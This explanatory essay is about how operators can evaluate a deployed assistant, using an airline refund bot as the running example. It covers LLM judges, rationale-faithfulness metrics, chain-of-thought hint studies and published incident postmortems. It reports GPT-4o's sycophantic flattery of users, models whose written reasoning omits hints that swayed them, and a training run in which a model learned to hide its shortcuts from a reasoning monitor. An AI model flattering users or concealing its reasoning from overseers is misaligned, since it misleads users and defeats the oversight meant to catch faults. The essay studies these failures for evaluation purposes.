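The second row is the most relevant to an operator, because a new live answer has no label yet. In that row, the judges came fairly close to the crowd workers' majority verdict, which had a κ of 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. This is a small test, but it supports keeping annotated rationales for common refund questions and showing them to the judge when a similar question comes in. The operator would still have to stop the judge from treating another customer's details as this customer's, the mistake that led Chhabra and colleagues' judge to reject 50 correct answers.

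### Self-preference and shared errors

A judge shows *self-preference* if it rates its own model's answers too highly. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, passed wrong answers more often when their own model had written them. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or used one it had written itself, and smaller when it had a human-written reference.

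The evidence on self-preference in newer models is less clear. When Farinas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score seven models, it ranked itself first. Judge models from Google and Alibaba also ranked GPT-5.4 first, and both gave it a higher score than it had given itself. But its lead over the second-ranked model was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so the researchers could neither confirm self-preference nor rule it out.

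An operator can reduce self-preference by choosing a judge from another company, but even an impartial judge may make the same factual error as the assistant. Tan and colleagues found such shared errors uncommon between models from different companies, but the judge and the assistant would both still rely on the outdated refund page. A judge's errors also limit how many human labels it can replace. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge no more accurate than the assistant can at most halve the number needed.

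A judge may also be worse at grading AI-written answers than human-written ones. *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German law questions, tests whether an automated judge could stand in for a human expert. GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on human-written answers and failed it on AI-written ones. Its scores for whether the legal result was correct correlated with human scores at 0.76 on the human-written answers and 0.62 on the AI-written ones. The judge may have shared some of the AI's mistakes, or fluent text may have made them harder to spot. Either way, an operator should validate its judge on answers from its own assistant, not on examples that staff wrote.

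### Why agreement among judges isn't proof

Many evaluations treat agreement among several judges as a sign of accuracy, but judges that rely on the same faulty source can all approve the same wrong answer. If three judges each misjudge 10% of answers independently, all three will be wrong together on only 0.1% of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and a unanimous verdict is almost certainly right. But if the airline's search function returns an outdated page for 5% of questions, and the assistant and all three judges rely on it, the judges will unanimously approve wrong answers to about 5% of questions.

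*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three judges agreed 89.4% of the time on whether answers were accurate, and presents this as evidence of reliability. Two of the judges belonged to the same model family, and the third was the model that had written the answers. The paper also cites much better evidence from earlier studies, in which grades produced with similar instructions agreed well with human labels.

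*PrivacyAlign* shows that human notes can raise judges' agreement with each other much more than their agreement with the researchers' labels. On a separate set of messages, the notes raised the average κ between pairs of judges from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks. Better judgment probably explains part of this increase, but judges that read the same notes would also agree more if the notes were wrong.

Automated judges can even match the average human score when experts disagree with each other. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision. Three automated judges noticed the omission and gave the answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The judges' scores were close to the human average of 5.3, but one examiner considered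 the missing provision almost fatal and the other two didn't.

A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two judges score 300 responses three times each. The judges gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the responses, but their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human annotators, and were too high by about 23 and 10 points out of 100. Both judges were small, old models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but any consistent judge can make the same mistake every time.

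Panels can still cancel out mistakes that only one member makes. *GPBam* (2026) cites earlier research on German exam scripts in which pooling three models improved agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15, on a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses. This gain came when the models had the full grading context.

### When checking is easier than answering

Defenders of automated judges reply that a judge doesn't always need to be able to answer a question to grade the answer. If a customer wants a flight under $400 with at most one stop that arrives before noon, the assistant may have to search hundreds of options, but the judge only has to check three facts about the one it chose. The argument holds for questions like this, but not for a customer who asks whether they can get a refund, because the judge has to find the right rule and apply it to the booking, which is the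 same work as answering.

The judge can also have better information and more time than the assistant. The airline could give the judge the booking record, a search restricted to current policy pages, and several minutes instead of a few seconds. This is compatible with *No Free Labels*, which concludes that people can trust a judge if it can answer the question itself or has a correct reference. Tools and documents let the judge answer more questions itself. Someone still has to keep the policy pages current, but that is less work than writing a reference answer to every question.

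Narrow yes-or-no criteria also help. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled verdicts of a judge that used specific criteria on questions about the European Union's AI Act. A true error rate of up to about 6% could still produce that result. If the reviewer saw the verdicts first, the agreement may also reflect what *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls the rubber-stamp effect. *BenGER* likewise found that automated scoring agreed most closely with people on dimensions with structured criteria. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that automated grades on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the examiners'.

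The airline could ask the judge "Does the refund rule in the answer apply to this customer's type of ticket?" instead of "Is this answer correct?" A judge with the booking record would then have a good chance of catching the flexible-ticket error. But somebody has to think of that criterion first, and it would take separate evidence to show whether judges can assess reasons reliably.

Defenders also object to treating human labels as the truth. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that human labelling is biased and inconsistent, and that judges trained on it inherit these faults. *BenGER* supports this, since its reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same answer differed by 24 points on average. But inconsistent human labels don't make a judge's verdict more accurate. Many of the airline's questions also have an answer that doesn't depend on opinion,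 because the booking system will either pay the refund or refuse it.

### Which questions need a reference

Supporters of automated judges are right about answers that software or a few simple lookups can check, such as a refund amount, a working link or a flight that meets stated conditions. They are probably also right about routine policy questions, if the judge has the current policy, the booking record and specific criteria. Even there, the safety results in *ShellBench* are a reason for people to read some of the answers the judge passes.

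Supporters of references are right about questions the judge can't answer with the information it has. These include difficult cases that combine several rules, exceptions only staff know, and questions for which the assistant and the judge would both find the same outdated page. A judge may pass most answers to such questions and still have a high average agreement with people, because the questions are rare.

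Neither side has a good solution when experts disagree, as the Thai examiners did. A single reference would hide the disagreement, and so would a judge's middling score. If the airline's staff can't agree whether a customer is due a refund, the airline has to settle its policy before it can measure how well the assistant applies it.

An operator can find out which group a type of question belongs to by having the judge answer some examples, with its usual tools and documents but without seeing the assistant's replies. Experts then mark the judge's answers. If many are wrong, the operator should not rely on the judge's passes for that type of question unless the operator gives the judge a reference. The operator should repeat the test whenever the judge model or the policy changes.

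## Can an assistant's reasons be checked without annotated reasons?

A judge given the right answer may still pass a reply that gives the wrong reason for it. Whether an operator needs annotated rationales to catch such replies depends on whether it wants to check that the stated reason is the one an expert would give (plausibility) or that the model actually used that reason (faithfulness).

A reason can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Suppose the airline has cancelled a customer's flight, and the customer also writes that somebody at the check-in desk promised a full refund. The assistant replies that the refund is due because the airline cancelled the flight. Any experienced agent would say the same, so the reason is plausible. But if the assistant agreed to the refund only because of the supposed promise, the reason is unfaithful, and the assistant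 may also refund a later customer who invents a promise. The original refund answer, with its flexible-ticket rule, could be faithful but implausible.

An annotator who reads these replies can see that the flexible-ticket rule doesn't apply, but can't see what the model relied on. Annotated rationales can show that a model's stated reasons are correct, but not that those reasons led to its answer. To test this, researchers change what the model reads and see how its answer changes, if at all.

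### Removing the cited text

*Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the model's confidence when the text it cites is missing:

comprehensiveness = confidence with all the text − confidence without the cited text

Suppose the airline's model gives "full refund" a probability of 0.90 when it has the whole policy and the booking record. An engineer deletes the sentence the model cited, and the probability drops to 0.30. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the sentence mattered a good deal to the answer.

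*Sufficiency* is the fall when the model sees nothing except the cited text:

sufficiency = confidence with all the text − confidence with only the cited text

If the probability is still 0.85 with only that sentence, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the sentence was almost enough by itself. A faithful reason should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues included both tests in *ERASER* alongside their scores for overlap with human marks, but neither test requires anyone to mark the right reason.

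A low comprehensiveness score can be misleading, though. If the policy states the refund rule twice, deleting the copy the model used will barely change its confidence.

### How human reasons score on these tests

If human reasons are the standard for good reasons, they should score well on the automated tests. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) checked this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets in which people had marked the words that justified an answer. The tasks included spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, judging film reviews and checking facts. They scored sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in confidence, so the 0.05 above would become 0.95, and higher is better.

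The human reasons often scored poorly. Their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four kinds of model in the study. On five of the six datasets, they were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler statistical models.

Carton and colleagues give two explanations. The annotators may have missed something relevant, or the model may not be using the evidence properly. In one of their examples, annotators checking the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 marked a passage that left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the next. The annotators marked those two words, which plainly contradict each other, but the model hadn't learned this, and sufficiency was 0.002.

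The tests can also go wrong by themselves. One model predicted "no attack" even when it had no text to read. For a harmless comment, where the annotators had rightly marked nothing, this empty reason got a sufficiency of 0.971. Carton and colleagues correct for such habits by comparing each score with what happens when the model gets no text at all. For comprehensiveness, the correction is:

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness ÷ fall in confidence with no text

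Suppose the airline's model gives "full refund" a probability of 0.25 with no text. Removing all the text then lowers that probability by 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, so the cited sentence scores 0.60 ÷ 0.65 = 0.92. After a similar correction to sufficiency, the marks on harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty reason.

A model's confidence can even fall while its answers improve. On a reading test, the passages people marked had a sufficiency of 0.85, so RoBERTa was less confident when it read only those passages, yet it answered more questions correctly that way. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa did better on the marked text alone than on the full text, at least when the researchers also trained it on such extracts.

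They also deleted some of the human-marked words at random. In film reviews, the marked words were very repetitive, so losing a few made little difference. In tasks that combined a document with a question or claim, the marked words depended on one another much more. Refund rules are probably like this, because a rule without its condition can mean something quite different.

Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales can't simply serve as a gold standard, and that people should interpret the automated scores cautiously. I think the results count against each standard only when someone uses it to measure the wrong thing. They are good evidence that human reasons don't describe how a model works, but a low score on the automated tests is a poor argument that a human reason is wrong. "Sits" still contradicts "laying" regardless of the model's confidence, and the airline's policy still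 determines who gets a refund.

The results cast more doubt on comparisons between models, since the same human reason can score worse with a more accurate model. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had settled. An operator can use the tests to find out whether a page affected one model's answer, but shouldn't rank two models by their scores.

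### Predicting the answer from the reason

Today's assistants explain themselves in their own sentences, which may not match any passage that an engineer could delete. *Simulatability* is how much a stated reason helps someone else predict the answer:

simulatability = accuracy of predictions with the reason − accuracy without it

The predictor can be a person or another model. If a model correctly predicts 60% of the assistant's refund decisions from the customers' questions alone, and 85% when it is also given the stated reasons, simulatability is the difference, 0.25.

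A reason can let readers predict the assistant's decision without explaining it. For example, the assistant might write, "You are due a full refund because you are entitled to all your money back," which only repeats the decision.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, try to repair this by measuring what a reason adds to a bare restatement. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the restatement is that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator. One model predicts the answer from the restatement, and another predicts it from the restatement and the reason together:

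REV = log(probability with restatement and reason) − log(probability with restatement only)

If a reason raises the answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.90, its REV score is about 0.41, using natural logarithms. A reason that adds nothing scores about 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0. In a test on commonsense questions, restatements scored low on REV but quite high on two versions of simulatability.

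But the restatement already contains the answer. As Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out, a model that can read it off with near certainty leaves a good reason nothing to add. Their own method tries to make the scoring model ignore giveaway words:

1. A small model predicts the answer from the reason alone. It is too weak to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways.
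2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so a reason for "yes" also exists in a version that hints at "no".
3. The researchers train the scoring model on all the versions with the original answer. This discourages it from relying on the giveaways, because they no longer go with one answer.

The RORA score measures how much the reason then improves the prediction compared with using the question alone. Jiang and colleagues tested the methods on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written reason for that question lists facts, such as that people can ride horses. The columns use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

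| Reason | Simulatability | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.138 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.406 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer as one statement | 0.376 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer only | 0.406 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Adding the answer to the facts doesn't make them a better explanation, so the top two rows should have similar scores, well above the rest. Only RORA's scores fit this pattern. REV was meant to stop a bare answer from scoring higher than the human-written facts, but it still scored the bare answer higher.

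RORA also ranked reasons from four language models in the same order as human readers did, but so did simulatability, a simpler score. This suggests simulatability may be good enough until a model starts giving the answer away in its reasons.

The airline would still need human labels to use either REV or RORA. Chen and colleagues trained REV's scoring models on human-written rationales, and RORA needs the right answer to every training question. Neither score measures whether a reason is true. The flexible-ticket rule adds information and strongly suggests a refund, so the refund answer would probably score well on both.

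### Which tests work on live conversations

| Test | What the operator needs | Can it score a conversation as it happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | The model's probabilities, or repeated runs | Usually not, but the operator can replay the log later |
| Changing a fact to see if the answer changes | Repeated runs with imitation tools | No, but the operator can replay the log later |
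| REV and RORA | Scoring models trained on labelled examples | Possibly, if the assistant chooses from a few fixed answers |
| Planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it | Runs with and without the hint | No |
| Having a judge read the conversation | The conversation, preferably with the model's written reasoning | Yes |

An operator that can't see the model's probabilities can estimate them by repeating the request. If nine out of ten runs promise a refund when the assistant has the policy page, and three out of ten do without it, comprehensiveness is about 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Ten runs with the page and ten without are enough to show a difference that large, but a difference of nine to seven could easily be due to chance.

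A replay can also test the stated reason directly. The refund answer relied on a deadline one day before departure, so an engineer could replay the conversation with departure only two hours away. If the assistant still promises the refund, the deadline probably had little to do with its decision. The engineer could also remove the airline's cancellation notice. If the assistant still promises the refund, it is probably applying the flexible-ticket rule to a basic ticket. These checks don't need an annotated rationale, but somebody has to choose which fact to change and know how the assistant should then answer.

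To score conversations as they happen, the operator mostly has to rely on a judge. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) studied whether more efficient ways of running a benchmark change its results. They had GPT-5.4-mini grade models' reasoning from 1 to 100 without seeing the correct answers. When they compressed the model Gemma 4 12B, its accuracy on 2,000 questions about social bias fell from 91.80% to 84.75%. Its wrong answers nearly doubled, but its average reasoning score only fell from 91.75 to 90.06.

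This doesn't prove that the judge missed bad reasoning. If only the 141 additional wrong answers lost marks, they lost about 24 points each (1.69 × 2,000 ÷ 141), even though the average fell by only 1.69. A model can also reason sensibly and then choose the wrong option. El Kady and colleagues used the same judge throughout and didn't test it, so it's unclear which explanation is right. Either way, an operator that watched only the average reasoning score would have had little warning.

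Such a judge can only assess what the model wrote, so its score measures plausibility at best. Netflix's reasoning agreement has the same limit, because it measures whether the judge gives the same reasons as the raters, not whether those reasons produced its verdict.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and operators can sometimes read it. Researchers test how complete this reasoning is by adding a hint to a question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favored that option, and another said that the option came from a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the hinted option, Young checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged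 the hint.

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which it changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the type of hint: models acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but acknowledged a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5%.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment, and also on the hints used, so an operator can't treat any of them as a fixed property of a model. The figures above come from a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any matching phrase and used a panel of models for the remaining cases, and it gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the judge gave 53.9% and the second method 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment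 but only 39% in an earlier one that Young cites, whose hints were less explicit.

The gap between the written reasoning and the reply is harder to dismiss. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their replies only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Customers usually see only the reply, and an operator that logs only replies loses most of this evidence.

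*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it leaves out a hint. For example, a hint such as a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at one option, where it finds an argument that convinces it. This is a fair objection if the question is what convinced the model. But an airline also needs to know whether a customer's remark can change who gets a refund, and reasoning that leaves out the remark won't show that.

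An airline's assistant gets much of its information from tools, such as a search of the customer's file, and models seem to be less open about that. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models also received evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or through a tool. The researchers then measured how often an answer followed those views without the written reasoning saying so:

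unstated influence = share of answers that follow the user's views × share of those whose reasoning doesn't say so

If half the answers follow the user's views and this is not mentioned in the reasoning for 40% of those, unstated influence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Unstated influence was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for all 15 models when the evidence came through a tool. Automated judges did the labelling, but a second judge from another company confirmed the main pattern. Political views are very different from refund rules, so the size of the effect may not be the same for an airline.

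Asking the models to name their sources narrowed the gap in seven of the 15, but in four of those the models had become less open about evidence in the user's message. An operator that looked only at the gap would have mistaken this for progress.

Gema and colleagues also tested a monitor that an operator could run live, using GPT-5.6-Luna to read single conversations and rate how far the model had tailored its answer to the user. Given one conversation with tailoring and one without, the monitor would rate the tailored one higher about 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the model's written reasoning as well as its reply added at most two percentage points, and nothing detectable when the evidence came through a tool. The monitor also tended to do worse where unstated influence was more common. It could help an operator choose which conversations to replay, but it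 would miss too many cases to replace the replays.

### When a score rewards good-looking reasons

Written reasoning becomes less informative if training rewards a model for making it look good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

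Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. A metric that counted admissions would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from 112 to about 459.

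The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them.

The same thing could happen at the airline if it trained its assistant to score well on its reasons. The assistant might learn to stop mentioning the flexible-ticket rule while still applying it. Annotated rationales wouldn't prevent this, and might make it easier, because they would show the model exactly which reason to write. Choosing between versions of the assistant by their reasoning scores creates the same pressure in a weaker form.

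The airline still has good reason to correct the explanations in its replies, because customers act on them. It should leave the written reasoning out of training and use low reasoning scores to find conversations worth replaying. After correcting the explanations, it should test the assistant on refund requests from customers with basic tickets for flights that are running as planned, to see whether the assistant has stopped applying the wrong rule or only stopped mentioning it.

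## Which failures each approach caught or missed in deployed assistants

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers already knew which answers were wrong, but operators of deployed assistants usually don't know this. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three occasions when their products got worse and their tests gave little or no warning. Companies seldom publish such accounts of faults they caught before release, so these cases can't show which method catches more failures overall. They are more useful for explaining why each method missed what it did.

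### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training reward, which had limited sycophancy.

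Before the release, results were generally good on fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in an experiment with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update.

The fixed tests missed the fault because none of them measured it. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems, but new versions did not have to pass a test for it. The airline could close this kind of gap fairly easily by adding test conversations in which a customer with a basic ticket keeps insisting on a refund, with "no refund" as the reference answer throughout.

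The user experiment had a deeper flaw because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and similar ratings had helped train the model. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably earn them even if its answers are no better. Adding more users could have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The signals after the full release were more useful. The update reached all users on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early use, user feedback and its own internal signals that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how much automated metrics contributed to this quick detection compared with user complaints, so the case is only weak evidence for automated monitoring.

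OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behavior even when users seem to like the new version, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes automated judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. Such conversations are roughly twice as likely to contain problems. This method could find many faults, but it is poorly suited to finding flattery, which tends to improve people's moods.

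### Serving faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them:

1. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
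2. From August 25, a configuration error sometimes led the models to produce very unlikely text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply.
3. Also in late August, a change to the software that selects each next word exposed an older bug, so the likeliest word sometimes dropped out of consideration. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, the airline's assistant might garble a booking number, get an error message and try again with the right one. The refund goes through, so a test that checks only the final booking database passes the conversation, even though the customer waited longer and may have read a confusing message. Annotators who label individual steps would record the mistake.

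The first fault was also too rare at the start to show up in an average. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others, the overall pass rate, even in tests on the live servers, would have fallen by only 0.16 points in early August (0.8% of requests × 20 points) and by about 3 points in the worst hour. With enough test runs, comparing the groups of servers would have revealed the full 20-point difference.

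Users noticed the decline, but their reports were hard to interpret. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server as the first, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one misrouted message, but on Amazon's cloud service the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but the company's engineers didn't immediately connect the two.

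Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't sent in as feedback. This made it easier to investigate complaints than to look for faults nobody had reported.

Engineers corrected the misrouting on September 4, after 30 days, and the correction took another two weeks to reach every platform. They reversed the second fault after eight days. The third lasted until September 12 in an older model, Opus 3. Detailed user reports helped identify and isolate the faults, according to Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

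Simpler checks might have caught some of this earlier. A rule that flags unexpected characters takes almost no effort to run, and Anthropic added one to its release process afterwards. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent absence of *unit tests*, which check a single component against a known correct output. His criticism is reasonable, at least for the third fault, because software can calculate exactly which words a model gives the highest probability. Engineers can therefore check that component against a correct output even when they have none for the assistant's answers. But the bug appeared only in certain configurations and changed when engineers turned on debugging tools, so a unit test could have missed it too.

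Anthropic's main response brings the two approaches closer together. The company developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems customers use, where a test question can go to the wrong server just as a customer's question can. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code

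In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

| Change | In effect | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 (34 days) | Slightly worse results and much faster replies |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 (15 days) | No problem |
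| An instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 (4 days) | No problem in the tests before release, but a 3% drop in one test from a wider set run later |

The first change was an error of judgment. The tests had correctly shown a small loss of quality, but Anthropic thought the shorter wait was worth it. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to see, and a live metric could easily have counted that as approval. Yet enough users complained that Anthropic reversed the decision. A fixed test can measure a loss of quality but not how much users mind it, so somebody has to ask them.

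The second change contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, to save money, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude therefore worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's staff, who use the product in their work. It appeared only after a long break, which a test conversation is unlikely to include. Two unrelated changes also made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

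The third change added an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. After the complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations each time. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Many such comparisons will produce some drops by chance, but a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

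This is the best result for fixed tests in the three cases. Users could tell that something was wrong, but only a controlled comparison on the same questions tied part of the loss to one line of instructions. A 3% difference would also be hard to see in live scores, which move for many other reasons.

Users can correctly notice that an assistant has got worse but misidentify the cause. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes people posting benchmarks and side-by-side outputs to work out what had changed. Many suspected that Anthropic had weakened the product to save computing power, which the company denied. After one user published a detailed analysis, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, told them that a change that hid the model's reasoning from view had no effect on the reasoning itself.

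Anthropic says it could find and fix the problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Programmers who work with an assistant for hours every day can tell when it gets worse. An airline can't count on the same help, because a customer who asks about a refund once a year has nothing to compare the answer with.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It will give changes that might reduce quality a longer trial period and release them gradually. More of its staff will also use the exact public version, since many had been using a version for testing new features.

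In 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that the underlying model service was unaffected, which it couldn't do the year before. The September 2025 promises may have helped with this, though they didn't prevent the new faults. Those faults were in the instructions, settings and memory around the model, which a test misses if it sends questions straight to the model.

### Testing a different product from the one people use

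Many tests query a model through its *developer interface*, which lets software send questions directly. This is convenient, but the model may answer without the instructions, memory and safeguards of the app that ordinary users see.

*The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared "field" replies, collected from users' own accounts, with offline replies from the same models. The researchers, from Cornell and Stanford, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in, paste in 13 prompts and copy back the replies. For the offline replies, they sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the developer interface, with no earlier conversation.

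The logged-in replies varied more than the offline ones on all nine prompts that asked for recommendations. When the prompt asked for companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of offline replies and 35% of logged-in ones. More variety isn't a fault here, because different people may want different recommendations.

The other four prompts were benchmark questions with stored answers. On one medical question, logged-in users between them received all four possible answers, so some of them got a wrong one. But the researchers had deliberately picked questions whose offline answers already varied, so this result is weak evidence of how often logged-in users get worse answers.

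They also simulated users by giving the models a conversation history or a user profile before each of 514 benchmark questions. Gemini consistently scored lower with these additions than in any of its ordinary runs. On 23% of the questions, adding histories produced at least one answer that GPT-4o mini hadn't given in ten ordinary runs. Another ten ordinary runs would also have produced some new answers, so the histories aren't responsible for all of that 23%.

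The study is good evidence that a model can answer differently through a consumer app than through a developer interface. It is weaker evidence that personalisation is the cause, because the two also differ in other ways, such as their instructions. The models are also old. But an operator can avoid the problem without knowing its cause. The airline can run its fixed questions through its real app, using test accounts with realistic bookings and earlier conversations.

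*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of what chatbots were telling voters before the US midterm elections in November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put popular search questions to seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate of outdated or inaccurate answers was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

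*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found a similar gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in a comparison of 2,400 answers from six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate, clear and complete answers to 89% of ordinary voting questions in English, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which they warn may lack the safeguards of the consumer products, so voters may have seen different answers. Asking the consumer apps a sample of the same questions would show how much the interface matters.

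Turning web search on or off can change what a test measures. Claude's training data ends at a fixed date, so without search it may not know about a new candidate. Anthropic ran more than 600 election prompts to check whether its models searched when they should. De la Fuente and colleagues turned search on to come closer to what a voter would see. A tester who left it off would measure how much the model remembers, and the airline would make the same mistake if it tested its assistant without access to the current policy pages.

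The voting tests also show that a score can easily miss omissions. Before grading, de la Fuente and colleagues listed everything a complete answer needed, including deadlines and exceptions. By this standard, 16% of the English answers were incomplete or unclear, while 12% were outdated or inaccurate. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English, and many had the right basic information but lacked details a voter would need. An operator that tests only in English would overestimate how well it serves customers who use other languages.

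States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports verifiable factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI search summaries in autumn 2025, and none in early 2026. Yet ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Every name it gave was a real candidate, so those answers would have scored perfectly on a metric that checks claims one at a time.

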